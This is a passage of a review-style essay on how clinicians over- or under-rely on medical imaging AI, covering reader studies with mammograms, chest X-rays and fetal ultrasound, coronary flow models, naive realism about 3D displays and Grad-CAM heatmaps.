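In 325 readings the residents changed only their confidence, usually upwards. They had to choose one of three reasons for each change: trust in the AI over their initial judgement (271 readings, 83%), an overlooked finding that the AI had highlighted (18), or "other/unclear" (36).

The 83% may be weaker evidence of blind faith than it looks, because the residents had kept their initial rating in these readings, which the wording of the trust option fits badly. There was no option for a resident who felt surer because the AI agreed, so some may have picked trust as the closest. Some of the 271 changes could therefore resemble the distrustful physician's.

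In their answers, the residents seldom said that the AI had shown them something new in the image. About 200 of the 325 changes concerned breasts in which the software had found nothing, so an unmarked image can apparently alter a reader's certainty too. Any reassurance from BreastView was also based on less imaging than the residents had. It had analysed only the two-dimensional mammograms, while they also had tomosynthesis, which shows the breast in thin slices.

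People can also give sincere reasons that are wrong. The clinicians in the knee MRI experiment denied that the AI had misled them, and the medical students in Hayden, Blanco and colleagues' *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI* (2026) did not reliably distinguish helpful AI influence from harmful influence. In *Artificial intelligence and clinical reasoning* (2026), general practice trainees in Germany did not describe automation bias as a major current problem. Their view is useful for planning a training course, but it is weak evidence of how often the bias occurs.

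### Physicians who saw the outcomes

Physicians often learn later how their patients fared, and this experience could correct misplaced trust in an AI. *Doctors vs. Algorithms* (Vinas, Blanco and Matute, 2026) tested this in two online experiments, with 105 and 118 physicians. Each physician saw 60 imaginary patients with an imaginary disease. An AI had supposedly classified half of the patients as highly sensitive to a new drug and half as having low sensitivity. For each patient, the physician decided whether to give the drug and immediately learned whether the patient had recovered.

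The labels were meaningless. In the first experiment, 70% of patients recovered with the drug and 20% without it, whatever their label. In the second, 70% recovered with or without the drug, so it had no effect. At the end, the physicians rated the drug's effectiveness for each group from 0 to 100. The correct rating was the difference between the two recovery rates, which was 50 in the first experiment and 0 in the second.

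| Experiment | AI label | Share treated | Mean rating | Correct rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | High sensitivity | 89% | 69.5 | 50 |
| First | Low sensitivity | 56% | 51.0 | 50 |
| Second | High sensitivity | 78% | 67.6 | 0 |
| Second | Low sensitivity | 37% | 47.2 | 0 |

In both experiments, the physicians rated the drug about 20 points higher for patients the AI had labeled highly sensitive. In the first experiment, their rating for the other patients was almost exactly right. In the second, they greatly overrated the drug for all patients.

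The physicians' treatment choices limited what they could learn. In the second experiment, the average physician treated 23 or 24 of the 30 "highly sensitive" patients and saw about 16 of them recover, which left only six or seven untreated patients for comparison. But a shortage of evidence can't be the whole explanation, because the same physician left about 19 of the "low sensitivity" patients untreated, and about 13 of those recovered.

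Here too, trust in the AI was not clearly linked to reliance on it. In the first experiment, the physicians rated the AI's reliability at 3.65 out of 5 on average, and those who rated it higher did not follow its labels noticeably more. But they gave these ratings after the task, and the sample was too small to rule out a modest link.

The experiments by Vinas and colleagues show mistaken beliefs surviving contrary evidence, but they do not measure overconfidence directly because the researchers did not ask the physicians how sure they were. The effect may not be specific to AI. The same researchers had found a similar pattern in lay volunteers in 2025, using labels that they did not explicitly attribute to an AI. People also tend to credit a useless treatment when most patients recover anyway, which may explain much of the overrating in the second experiment, though not the difference between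 the two labels.

The physicians may have had good reason to defer to the AI. They knew nothing about the disease, had been trained to accept established classifications, and were not told whether the AI had been tested. Vinas and colleagues suspect that physicians would have given the recoveries more weight if they had known the system was experimental. *Warning people about the risk of AI error* (2026) offers some support, since a warning reduced the bias that students picked up from an AI in a similar task. Deference could justify giving the drug more often to patients with the favourable label, at least at first. The final ratings of how well the drug had worked are harder to justify this way, because each physician had seen 60 outcomes by then.

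## Three-dimensional anatomical models and the appearance of accuracy

Labels only a few words long swayed the physicians in Vinas and colleagues' experiments. Software also infers a coloured 3D model of a patient's heart from a scan, but the model looks like much stronger evidence than a label because it resembles the organ. Good graphics can make an inaccurate model look as lifelike as an accurate one.

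### From scan slices to a coloured surface

A CT scanner produces a stack of grey slices made up of voxels, each of which represents a small block of tissue with a single brightness value. A voxel at the edge of an artery contains both blood and vessel wall, so its brightness is an average of the two and doesn't show exactly where the boundary lies. The heart also moves during the scan, which can blur the edge further. A radiologist looking at the slices can see the blur and allow for it.

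Segmentation then assigns each voxel to a structure. The software may calculate that one voxel is 51% likely to lie inside the artery and another 99% likely, but it has to include or exclude each one to build a solid object. If it includes both, they look the same. *FFR-CT* (Stankowski, Pellizzon and colleagues, 2026), a review of software that estimates blood flow in the heart's arteries, reports that the software can trace the channel too narrow because calcium in the artery wall looks larger on CT than it is. The review also reports that movement or weak contrast dye can lead the software to trace the channel too wide or leave out a branch.

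Next, the software fits a surface around the voxels it has kept. The raw boundary looks like a staircase, so developers usually smooth it. Smoothing makes the model look more plausible, since real arteries have no steps, but it also removes roughness that might have helped a viewer notice an uncertain edge.

Colours on the model's surface show further results, such as the type of deposit in the artery wall or an estimate of blood pressure. These results have their own errors, and the software's estimate may be much less certain for one stretch of artery than for another in the same colour.

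Rendering finally turns the coloured surface into a picture with light, shadow and perspective. The shine on the artery comes from a simulated light. The viewer sees one side at a time and has to rotate the model to see what is behind it. *Why Not Make Interfaces Better than 3D Reality?* (2004) cites user studies in which hidden objects and disorienting navigation slowed people down, both in 3D interfaces and in the real world.

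Some of the worst scans are excluded before they are made into models. Stankowski and colleagues report that between 3% and 25% of heart scans are unsuitable for flow analysis, and that movement accounts for about 80% of the exclusions. A clinician who receives a model can therefore assume that the scan met some minimum standard, but the model can look polished whether the scan barely met that standard or was excellent.

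### An error of a quarter of a millimetre

Suppose an artery is 2 mm wide and the software misplaces its edge by 0.25 mm on each side. That is about half the size of the smallest detail that a heart CT typically shows. The artery will measure either 1.5 mm or 2.5 mm, and because area depends on the square of the diameter, its cross-section comes out at 56% or 156% of the true value:

(1.5 ÷ 2)² ≈ 0.56 and (2.5 ÷ 2)² ≈ 1.56

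The surface looks equally smooth in both cases. Zooming in doesn't help, because the computer can enlarge a surface indefinitely even though the scan contains no further detail.

The error has a larger effect on estimates of blood flow. By Poiseuille's law, a vessel's resistance to flow is inversely proportional to the fourth power of its diameter, which is why Stankowski and colleagues stress the need for sharp scans. Flow software reports the blood pressure beyond a narrowing as a fraction of the pressure in the aorta. Suppose the 2 mm stretch is a narrowing that provides 10% of the total resistance, and the small vessels beyond it provide the other 90%. The true fraction is then 0.90.

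| Diameter in the model | Area | Resistance of the narrowing | Pressure fraction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 mm | 56% of true | 316% of true | 0.74 |
| 2.0 mm (true) | 100% | 100% | 0.90 |
| 2.5 mm | 156% of true | 41% of true | 0.96 |

The first figure in the last column is 0.90 ÷ (0.90 + 0.316). Cardiologists generally regard a fraction above 0.80 as reassuring and one of 0.75 or less as a sign that the narrowing is probably restricting the heart's blood supply. Tracing the edge a quarter of a millimetre too far inwards would therefore turn a reassuring result into a worrying one.

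Real flow software is much more complex than this calculation, and random errors along an artery would partly cancel out. But calcium tends to make the software trace the channel too narrow, so the errors in a heavily calcified artery may all be in the same direction.

### Naive realism about displays

In *Naive Realism*, Smallman and St. John (2005) proposed a theory of why people trust lifelike displays too much. Over several years of testing displays for the US Navy, they had repeatedly found that users preferred the realistic version and expected to do better with it, but did worse. They called this misplaced faith naive realism.

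Their explanation starts from everyday sight, which feels easy, accurate and complete, so people assume they will take in everything a realistic screen shows. But seeing is hard work for the brain, which fills in much of the scene with assumptions, and people don't notice when those assumptions are wrong.

In a perspective picture, for example, depths shrink faster than widths as objects get further away, but people tend to assume that both shrink at the same rate. They therefore underestimate distances towards the back of the scene. Smallman and St. John report that 71% of a large sample of line drawings by psychology students contained this mistake. The errors become noticeable only beyond arm's length, so reaching for a cup doesn't correct them.

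The Navy's users also liked miniature 3D ships and aircraft more than the usual abstract symbols, but they identified the symbols better in tests of naming, memory and visual search. Designers had made the symbols easy to tell apart, whereas real aircraft look much alike. A realistic picture of an aircraft also combines its direction and its angle of climb, which viewers can confuse.

In other experiments, users watching a busy display sometimes detected changes at close to chance, and they overestimated how many they would spot. A plain table of the changes cut response times by as much as 80% and eliminated misses. Many participants expected a high-speed replay to help, but they performed worse with it than with no aid because they missed new changes while watching the old ones.

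In experiments from 2001, St. John, Smallman and two colleagues found that 3D views helped people understand the shape of blocks and terrain but made it harder to judge relative positions and distances. Which way an artery loops around a tumour is a question about shape, so a 3D model may show it to a surgeon faster than a hundred slices would. But the model is a poor way to judge by eye whether the gap between the artery and the tumour is 3 mm or 5 mm.

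Since then, performance evaluations have often found that more realism makes people do worse, according to *Naïve Realism* (2011), a later article on the same theory. Users may still have sensible reasons for wanting realism. Smallman and St. John acknowledge that people may fear a designer will leave out something they need when simplifying a display. Doctors have good reason for this fear, since a standard diagram of the heart would not show the unusual course of a particular patient's artery.

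The naval results may not carry over fully to medicine. A doctor can usually rotate a heart model, which gives information about depth that a still picture lacks, and can often measure distances with software. The theory also concerns what people can extract from a correct picture. A doctor who trusts a badly segmented artery makes a different mistake, because they could perceive the model perfectly and still be wrong about the patient.

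### Brain images and their failed replications

*Seeing is believing* (McCabe and Castel, 2007) seemed to show that lifelike pictures also make claims more believable outside navies and hospitals. In the study, 156 students read three short articles about invented brain research, each with a conclusion that the data didn't support. In one, the conclusion was that watching television improves mathematical ability because both activities involve the same part of the brain. Each student saw one article with a brain image, one with a bar graph and one with no picture, and rated from 1 to 4 whether the scientific reasoning made sense. Ratings were highest with the brain image, although the image added no information to the text.

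In a second experiment, 128 students gave higher ratings to articles with a brain image than to articles with an equally complex coloured map of brain activity. This result is weak because it meets the usual standard of statistical significance only in a one-sided test. In the third, 108 students read a real news article on using brain scans to detect lies, and those who saw a brain image agreed more with the article's conclusion.

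Michael, Newman and colleagues (2013), in *On the (non)persuasive power of a brain image*, tried to build on the third experiment, which had produced the largest effect, but had trouble reproducing it. They then ran ten replications with 1,971 people. When they combined these with the original data, a brain image raised agreement by 0.07 points on the four-point scale, with a plausible range from 0.00 to 0.14, compared with the original estimate of 0.26.

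Scientific language had a clearer effect than brain images. Michael and colleagues repeated an experiment in which irrelevant sentences about the brain had made explanations of psychology more satisfying. Across the original experiment and five replications, the sentences raised ratings by 0.40 points on a seven-point scale. The articles in the brain-image experiments already contained such language, so adding a picture may have had little further effect.

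Some brain images may still persuade more than others. In *Different clues from different views* (Keehner, Mayberry and Fischer, 2011), 31 non-experts rated five kinds of brain image for qualities linked to realism, and 122 other people then saw the images with invented articles. Some images influenced these readers more than others, but Michael and colleagues point out that nobody read an article without an image. Each reader also saw all five kinds, which may have encouraged comparisons that a doctor with one model on the screen would not make.

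These experiments provide weak support for the idea that a realistic picture makes any claim more believable. They also differ considerably from the medical case, because the brain image was decoration that readers could ignore without losing any information, whereas a cardiologist's 3D model contains the finding itself. Doctors may still trust a model more than the same measurements in a table, even though a decorative picture failed to persuade students.

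### Reading a coronary flow model

Flow models of the heart's arteries show how a doctor can misread a 3D display even when the software has made no mistake. A narrowed artery does not always restrict blood flow enough to matter, and it is often hard to tell whether it does from its shape alone. Stankowski and colleagues report that about 21% of patients with mild narrowings have abnormal flow results, while about 28% of those with severe narrowings have normal ones.

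In the most reliable test, which is invasive, a cardiologist threads a wire with a pressure sensor into the artery and directly measures the pressure fraction, known as fractional flow reserve. Heartflow's software estimates the same fraction from a CT scan. It segments the arteries, estimates resting blood flow from the mass of the heart muscle, and assumes an average pressure in the aorta. It also assumes that the drug used in the invasive test would lower the resistance of the small vessels to about 24% of its resting level. It then solves the equations of fluid flow throughout the model. The colour at each point therefore depends partly on values taken from other people.

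Each colour stands for a range of pressure fractions. The colours don't show damaged tissue or the amount of fatty deposit, although Heartflow's separate plaque display also uses colour. Grey marks vessels too small to model, generally those under 1.8 mm wide, and an X marks a completely blocked artery. A physician who took grey to mean healthy would make an error of omission.

A low value near the end of an artery can be misleading. Blood pressure falls gradually along even a healthy artery, so the value there is often low whether or not a particular narrowing is to blame. In *Coronary CT Angiography-derived Fractional Flow Reserve Testing* by Nørgaard, Fairbairn and colleagues (2019), a group of experts recommends reading the value 1 to 2 cm beyond the narrowing. The pressure may briefly recover closer to the narrowing, which can make it look less serious than it is.

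One of their cases is a 65-year-old woman with chest pain and a moderate narrowing near the start of a major artery. The value was 0.85 at 16 mm beyond the narrowing, which suggests that the narrowing wasn't seriously restricting flow, and 0.76 at the end of the artery. A hurried physician who looked for the worst colour on the model could blame the narrowing and send her for an invasive test that she might not need.

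This kind of misreading could be common. In studies cited by Nørgaard and colleagues, 35% to 44% of patients with a positive result at the end of the artery had a negative one when doctors read the value just beyond the narrowing. *Prevalence of pathological FFRCT values without coronary artery stenosis* reports falsely abnormal values in up to a third of marathon runners who had no symptoms and no narrowing.

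In these cases, the software's calculation could be accurate at every point. The false positive arises because the physician uses a value from one place to judge a narrowing in another. A study that planted errors in the software's output wouldn't detect this problem, since the physician isn't following wrong advice.

The best place to read the value is less settled than the recommendation might suggest. *Detecting lesion-specific ischemia in patients with coronary artery disease* compared readings at several positions with the invasive test, using a score on which 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. Readings 2 cm beyond the narrowing scored 0.857, compared with 0.768 at 1 cm and 0.770 at the end of the artery. *Comparison of diagnostic performance in on-site based CT-derived fractional flow reserve measurements* found that neither 1 cm nor 2 cm was clearly better, though both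 did better than the lowest value in the artery.

In the same comparison, reading closer to the narrowing, at 1 or 2 cm, removed false positives but missed some patients whose narrowing restricted flow, whereas the lowest value caught every such patient. A low value at the far end may also reflect disease spread along the whole artery, as *Prognostic Value of Coronary Computed Tomography Angiography–Derived Fractional Flow Reserve* notes. Ignoring the far end altogether would therefore be a mistake.

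Even in the right place, a value such as 0.80 looks more precise than it is. At 2 cm, the computed values agreed with the invasive ones on average, but individual values could differ by about 0.12 in either direction. A computed 0.80 could therefore correspond to a measured value from about 0.68 (clearly abnormal) to 0.92 (clearly normal). Stankowski and colleagues say that about half of narrowings with computed values between 0.75 and 0.80 turn out to restrict flow when a cardiologist tests them with a wire.

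Nørgaard and colleagues advise starting with the original CT scan, finding each narrowing and matching it to a place on the model. They expect imaging specialists to do this. A general physician who opens the model without that training may see the colours easily but not know which of them matters.

### Better answers and better plans

The models can still be useful despite these problems. In a trial of 103 patients cited by Stankowski and colleagues, flow models agreed with the invasive test about 84% of the time, compared with 59% for CT scans alone. Most of the improvement came from fewer false alarms. A later trial of 252 patients found a smaller advantage, 73% compared with 64%. Across 43 studies, the models were right about 82% of the time.

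However, the comparisons test the calculation, not the 3D picture. The CT result in these trials depended on whether the artery looked at least half blocked, and the flow model added information about pressure. A plain list of pressure values might have improved the diagnosis just as much. Agreement with the invasive test also does not measure how sure a physician feels after looking at the model, so these accuracy figures cannot show whether the display makes doctors overconfident.

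There is similar evidence on surgical planning. In the SYNTAX III REVOLUTION trial, teams of surgeons and cardiologists planned treatment for patients with severe disease in several arteries. Adding flow results to the anatomy changed the treatment plan in about 7% of patients and the choice of arteries to treat in 12%. These changes weren't necessarily improvements, but plans based on CT and flow models agreed very closely with those based on invasive imaging.

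Surgeons in the FASTTRACK-CABG study performed bypass operations planned from CT and flow models, using invasive imaging only when they needed it. Of the 96 patients who had follow-up scans, 43.8% met the researchers' strict standard for restoring blood supply. All the surgeons worked this way, so the study shows the approach is feasible but not that it improves operations.

Software can also predict the result of a stent, a small tube that holds an artery open, by widening the narrowed part of the model and recalculating the flow. Stankowski and colleagues describe the predictions as highly accurate. A randomized trial is now testing whether planning with CT and flow models helps patients. The evidence on outcomes so far is mixed. A recent meta-analysis found that patients with stable chest pain who had flow modelling underwent fewer invasive imaging tests but more procedures to open or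 bypass arteries, with no difference in later adverse events.

A 3D model may also help a surgeon in ways that diagnostic accuracy doesn't measure, such as by helping the whole team agree on where to cut. The surgeon will see the real anatomy during the operation and can correct some mistakes, whereas a general physician who uses a model to decide against a referral may have no such chance.

### The overtrust argument

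The worry about 3D medical displays can be set out as an argument:

1. A realistic appearance makes an AI's finding more credible.
2. The model leaves out uncertainty that is visible in the scan or in the software's calculations.
3. Non-specialists can't check the model against the original slices.
4. Non-specialists therefore trust the model more than its accuracy warrants.

The second premise has the best medical support. The review by Stankowski and colleagues shows how blurred edges and assumptions about blood flow affect the final values, and a single colour can't show a range from 0.68 to 0.92. A report could include a warning about image quality, so the problem is with common designs rather than 3D models themselves.

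The third premise is plausible given how doctors train, but it is too strong. A general physician who cannot trace an artery may still see that a scan is badly blurred, or could ask a radiologist. The small study by Kim and colleagues gives the premise some indirect support because false marks misled the least experienced readers most, though those readers could look at the original images.

The first premise is the weakest. The naval experiments show that people prefer realistic displays and overestimate their own performance with them, but the users were not judging whether a computer's diagnosis was correct. The brain-image experiments tested credibility, but the effect nearly disappeared when other researchers repeated them. Neither set of experiments shows that doctors believe a finding more because it appears on a realistic model.

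Even if all three premises were true, the conclusion wouldn't follow. A physician who knows they can't check the model might trust it less. Another might start out too suspicious of AI, and a realistic display might raise their trust to about the right level.

The experiments on planted errors in mammograms and brain scans used ratings and marks, so they can't separate the effect of realism from the effect of the advice. Experimenters could test the argument directly by planting segmentation errors, such as a missing branch or an artery that is too narrow, and showing the same findings to one group as outlines on the original slices and to another as a 3D model. A third group could see a rough, unshaded version of the model, which would help show whether any difference came from the lifelike finish or from the third dimension.

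As in other reader studies, the researchers would need to report results separately for the software's correct and wrong findings and record the physicians' confidence. A 3D model that led physicians to accept more correct and wrong findings could still improve their decisions overall if the software was usually right.

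## Heatmaps, boxes and other marks on images

A heatmap or a box leaves the original image visible underneath, unlike a 3D model, which replaces the scan with a new picture, so a clinician with the right training can check the software's finding immediately. Experimenters have found conflicting results on whether marks help clinicians catch the software's mistakes, partly because they used different marks and produced the mistakes in different ways.

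### How software computes a heatmap

Most software that reads medical images is a neural network, a long chain of calculations that developers adjust until it gives the right answers on training images. The network converts an X-ray into coarser and coarser grids. Each square of the last grid holds a list of numbers that measure how strongly different learned patterns appear in that part of the image. *Fool Me Once?* (Kayser, Menzat and colleagues, 2024) used a chest X-ray network whose last grid has 7 × 7 squares, each holding numbers for 1,024 patterns. The network calculates a score for each diagnosis from this grid.

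For their heatmaps they chose Grad-CAM, a common method that works backwards from one score, such as the score for pneumonia. It first calculates gradients. A gradient is the rate at which the score would change if a pattern became slightly stronger in one square. Averaging a pattern's gradients over all the squares gives the pattern a weight, which is positive if the pattern tends to raise the pneumonia score and negative if it tends to lower it. The heat in each square is then:

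heat = max(0, sum over all patterns of weight × strength in that square)

Suppose a network had only two patterns, one that responds to haze (weight 0.6) and one that responds to sharp edges (weight −0.4):

| Part of the X-ray | Haze | Edges | Weighted sum | Heat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lower lung | 5 | 1 | 2.6 | 2.6 |
| Upper lung | 2 | 0 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| Collarbone | 1 | 4 | −1.0 | 0 |

The software enlarges the grid to cover the X-ray, smooths the boundaries between squares and converts their values into colours, often with red for the highest.

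The heatmap is cruder than it looks. If the X-ray covers 35 cm of the patient from side to side, each of the seven squares across the image is 5 cm wide, and smoothing cannot show where in a square a 1 cm nodule lies. The formula also removes evidence against the diagnosis by turning negative sums into zero, as it does for the collarbone. Software usually scales the colours to the hottest square on each map, so a doubtful diagnosis can produce a patch as red as a near-certain one does.

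A more basic limitation is that gradients only describe what affects the network's score. If the network mistakes a fold of skin for pneumonia, the heatmap will show the fold in red because it raised the score. A heatmap may also misrepresent what affected the score. Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues, in *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence*, cite research in which many heatmap methods produced explanations that did not depend on the network.

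### Boxes and similar cases

Developers usually train detection software on images in which experts have marked the lesions. A box therefore has a specific meaning, such as "there is a fracture here", and a reader can look inside it and agree or disagree. A heatmap is meant to show which parts of the image influenced the network's output, and these may not be the lesion. For example, a network might learn to recognise a collapsed lung from the drain that doctors insert to treat it. The heatmap would then colour the drain red, and the diagnosis would still often be right.

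Other software retrieves a similar earlier image with a known diagnosis for the clinician to compare with the new one. The network that Nicolson and colleagues tested compares parts of an ultrasound image with parts of its training images, and they explained its reasoning to users with the phrase "this looks like that". Checking such a comparison takes more work than looking inside a box, because the clinician has to decide whether the two images share the features that matter for the diagnosis or merely look alike.

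### A place to check, or a reason to believe

The argument for marks is that they show clinicians where to check, which takes less work than searching the whole image. In a 2023 experiment by Gaube and colleagues, internal and emergency medicine physicians read chest X-rays significantly better after receiving annotated AI advice, while radiologists improved only slightly, according to AuntMinnieEurope's *AI advice on x-rays improves interpretation among nonexperts*. The BreastView experiment also gives the argument some support. When residents changed only their confidence, they mostly cited trust in the AI, but when they changed the BI-RADS rating itself, Cîrlig and colleagues found a fairly even split between trust, an overlooked finding that the AI had highlighted, and other or unclear reasons.

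The argument against marks is that they make a wrong answer look reasoned. Software can produce a heatmap for every diagnosis it gives, including the wrong ones, and a physician may treat the heatmap as evidence in its own right. Suppose a physician thinks pneumonia is as likely as not, and an AI that is right 80% of the time diagnoses pneumonia. The physician should now put the probability at 80%. A physician who counted the heatmap as a second, equally reliable opinion would arrive at 94%:

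0.8² ÷ (0.8² + 0.2²) ≈ 0.94

The heatmap comes from the same score as the diagnosis. Unless the physician can judge the marked area, the heatmap adds no evidence for the diagnosis, and the extra 14 points are overconfidence.

To test when each argument applies, Kayser and colleagues asked three radiologists to rate, from 1 to 7, how factually correct each of the AI's explanations was, separately from whether its diagnosis was right. One can be right when the other is wrong. For example, a heatmap might correctly mark a hazy area at the base of a lung, but the AI might attribute the haze to pneumonia when it comes from a partly collapsed lung.

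The researchers then had 85 doctors and medical students, none of them specialist radiologists, judge 80 chest X-rays each with heatmaps, written explanations, both or neither. The AI was wrong on 30% of the images. Explanations helped when their quality matched the diagnosis, since a poor explanation gave away a wrong diagnosis and a good one supported a right diagnosis. They did harm when the two didn't match. A good explanation misled participants into accepting a wrong diagnosis, and a poor one put them off a right one. (Written explanations led to over-reliance, which adding a heatmap reduced.)

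### When the heatmap gives the error away

*Measuring the impact of AI in the diagnosis of hospitalized patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and Shepard, 2023) tested whether a heatmap that marks the wrong part of the body is an effective warning. In the study, 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants read descriptions and viewed chest X-rays of patients with acute respiratory failure, then judged whether the cause was pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. They judged two cases without AI and six with an AI's predictions. According to The Hospitalist, 226 of them also saw heatmaps and 231 did not.

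University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes a study in which researchers deliberately trained some of the models to be biased. One model gave a high probability of pneumonia to anyone aged 80 or over. Its heatmaps highlighted signs of age, such as low bone density, and left the lungs largely unmarked.

AuntMinnieEurope's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy* reports that clinicians working alone were right 73% of the time. With a reasonably accurate AI, they were right 75.9% of the time, or 77.4% if they also saw heatmaps. With a biased AI, their accuracy fell to 61.7% without heatmaps and 63.9% with them. Heatmaps recovered about two of the 11 percentage points lost with the biased AI, and that gain could be due to chance.

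Sarah Jabbour, who led the study, said that clinicians have to understand what an explanation shows before they can use it. Two-thirds of the participants did not know that an AI could be systematically biased by patients' demographics, so many had little reason to see a warning when the heatmap coloured the collarbone. They may have attributed it to a blurry picture. The experiment dates from 2022 and early 2023, and clinicians who have used heatmaps since then might do better, but the result is strong evidence against assuming that clinicians will recognise an error because it is visible.

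The results of a 2026 experiment on mammograms suggest the opposite. Filippo Pesapane and colleagues asked six breast radiologists to read 200 examinations three times, at least a month apart: first alone, then with an AI's BI-RADS-like ratings, and finally with the ratings and Grad-CAM heatmaps. The researchers had shifted 30% of the AI's ratings by one category without telling the radiologists. To test automation bias, they showed the radiologists half of the shifted ratings before the radiologists gave their own. To test anchoring, they showed the other half only after the radiologists had answered, and then let them revise their answers.

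AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists -- and make the error more persuasive* reports that, with ratings alone, the radiologists showed automation bias in 65 of 180 readings (36.1%) and anchoring in 61 (33.9%). With heatmaps, the counts fell to 32 (17.8%) and 31 (17.2%). When the researchers had not shifted the ratings, accuracy rose from 86.2% unaided to 90.1% with the AI and heatmaps.

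The heatmaps may not account for the whole halving, because they always came last, on each radiologist's third look at the same mammograms. Familiarity with the images or the AI could account for some of the improvement. The effect was also smaller in the researchers' statistical model than in the raw counts. In the model, the odds of automation bias with heatmaps were 0.56 times the odds without them, which would bring 36.1% down to about 24%.

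It is also unclear why a heatmap should expose this kind of error. A patch of colour over a lump shows that the network responded to it, but the radiologist needs to know whether the lump belongs in BI-RADS category 3 (probably benign) or 4 (suspicious), and the patch could look the same in either case. The heatmap may have made radiologists examine the lump again before they accepted the rating.

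Another possibility is that the heatmaps did not match the wrong ratings. If the researchers changed only the ratings, the heatmaps still reflected the network's original, usually better, assessment. A compact patch over a lump might then look odd beside a rating that the researchers had lowered. When real software makes a mistake, the rating and the heatmap come from the same faulty calculation and are more likely to agree. Jabbour and colleagues avoided this problem by training models that made real errors, so the heatmaps matched those errors.

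Whether an explanation helps clinicians catch an error also depends on the kind of error. *Examining explainable artificial intelligence in TNM staging with PET-CT* (2026) studied software that works out how far a cancer has spread. In its interviews, one type of explanation let radiologists catch mistakes about individual lesions but not faults in how the software combined the lesions into a stage. Marks also can't help with a lesion that the software has missed, such as the unflagged cancers that readers in Taib and colleagues' study looked at less.

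### Boxes and quick agreement

Duboust, in *Study cautions radiologists not to over-rely on AI tools for diagnosis*, describes a 2024 experiment with 220 physicians, of whom 132 were radiologists and the rest worked in internal or emergency medicine. Each read eight chest X-rays with advice from a simulated AI, which was correct on six and wrong on two. The researchers randomly assigned each physician to see either "local" explanations, which drew a box around the area that supposedly led to the diagnosis, or "global" ones, which showed a typical X-ray of that diagnosis for comparison.

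When the advice was correct, physicians were right in 92.8% of cases with local explanations and 85.3% with global ones. When it was wrong, they were right in only 23.6% of cases with local explanations and 26.1% with global ones. Those last two figures are too close to show a difference, especially since each physician saw only two cases with wrong advice. No physicians read the X-rays without AI or with AI advice but no explanation, so the experiment can't show whether either type of explanation made wrong advice more persuasive.

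At face value, accuracy was 7.5 points higher with boxes than with similar cases when the AI was right, and 2.5 points lower when it was wrong. Boxes would therefore give better average accuracy unless the AI was wrong more than three-quarters of the time. A hospital whose worst errors were much more serious than its typical ones might still prefer to show similar cases, even though that display is slower.

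Physicians also accepted advice faster when it came with a box, whether the advice was right or wrong. The researchers called this "simple trust", meaning reliance without verification. Speed alone is weak evidence of that, because a box also makes checking faster by showing physicians where to look. But a physician who quickly accepts a wrong finding either didn't check it or couldn't judge what the box contained.

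When the AI's advice was correct, physicians who weren't radiologists did better when shown boxes than when shown similar cases only if the AI reported high confidence, while radiologists did so only if it reported low confidence. The experimenters had drawn tighter boxes for high-confidence findings. Perhaps an emergency physician needs to see the exact spot, while a radiologist can use a large, vague box and needs no help with an obvious finding.

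### A heatmap without a diagnosis

In the experiments described so far, readers saw the AI's diagnosis along with the mark. Rainey, Bond and colleagues (2025), in *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, showed them separately. In their study, 54 student and 40 qualified radiographers each read three X-ray examinations of the arm or hand from a set of 21. Participants first decided whether there was anything abnormal, then saw a heatmap, and later saw the AI's verdict with a percentage for its confidence. The AI had done well in the laboratory but was right on only 12 of these 21 examinations, and it reported 99.3% confidence in one of its wrong answers.

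| Examinations | Correct alone | After heatmap | After verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI right | 49.2% | 49.2% | 62.6% |
| AI wrong | 62.3% | 58.8% | 57.5% |
| Abnormality present | 62.7% | 58.5% | 70.3% |
| No abnormality | 47.8% | 48.6% | 53.4% |

When the AI was right, accuracy improved only after the verdict, not after the heatmap. On examinations with an abnormality, accuracy fell after the heatmap and then rose after the verdict, and neither change is likely to be due to chance.

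The order may explain why. A network that classifies a wrist as normal can still produce a heatmap, and nobody can tell from the colours alone which diagnosis they support. A student who had correctly spotted a fracture might see the colours highlight somewhere else and conclude that the fracture wasn't real. Students said they changed their minds after 23.5% of heatmaps, compared with 14.3% for qualified radiographers.

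These figures are weak evidence of how often this would happen in a hospital, because more than four in ten participants viewed the X-rays on a phone, and they were right only about half the time to begin with. Their trust in the AI fell by 0.7 points on a 0-to-5 scale, which was reasonable given how often it was wrong.

### Differences between readers

Expertise could explain some of the conflict between these experiments, because a specialist can better judge whether a marked area makes medical sense. Pesapane's readers were breast radiologists, while Jabbour's worked in general hospital medicine. But in Pesapane's experiment, the least experienced radiologists gained most from the heatmaps. Their rate of automation bias fell from 41.7% to 20.0%, while the rate for the most experienced fell from 30.0% to about 17%. Each group had two people, so a single careful reader could have produced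 much of the difference.

The main result has the same problem, because six radiologists supplied all 360 of the readings with shifted ratings, and readings by one person tend to resemble each other. The small number of readers limits how far the result applies to other radiologists, however many mammograms each of them reads. Jabbour's experiment provides firmer evidence in this respect because it included 457 clinicians, though it tested a different task.

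AI explanations often make little difference to clinicians' performance on average. *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine*, a 2026 review, found 13 studies that measured the effect of explanations of all kinds. Five reported an improvement, six no effect and two a decline. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, also a 2026 review, describes an experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain MRIs. Their accuracy was 82.5% alone, 87.7% with an AI's predictions, and 88.5% with both predictions and heatmaps. Adding heatmaps therefore gave about seven more correct answers out of 875, which could be chance. Clinicians may still like heatmaps. In a survey covered by the same review, 97 clinicians rated Grad-CAM heatmaps as highly understandable and trustworthy, but the survey did not test whether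 the heatmaps improved their decisions.

Nicolson and colleagues found that a small average effect can also hide large gains and losses. They asked nine sonographers and an obstetric registrar to estimate the age of a fetus by eye from an ultrasound image of its head. None of them had trained in this exact task, because sonographers normally take measurements to estimate age. Each participant judged 65 images alone, then with the AI's estimates, and then with both the estimates and the AI's explanations, which paired heatmaps with similar parts of earlier images.

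Participants' average error fell from 23.5 days when they worked alone to 15.7 with the AI's estimates, and to 14.3 when explanations were added. The last drop could be chance, but participants' confidence in their own estimates also rose slightly at that stage. Compared with seeing the estimates alone, six of the ten participants did better with explanations, by up to 7.1 days, and four did worse, by up to 4.6. Four of the ten changed by less than 1.5 days in either direction, which may be noise.

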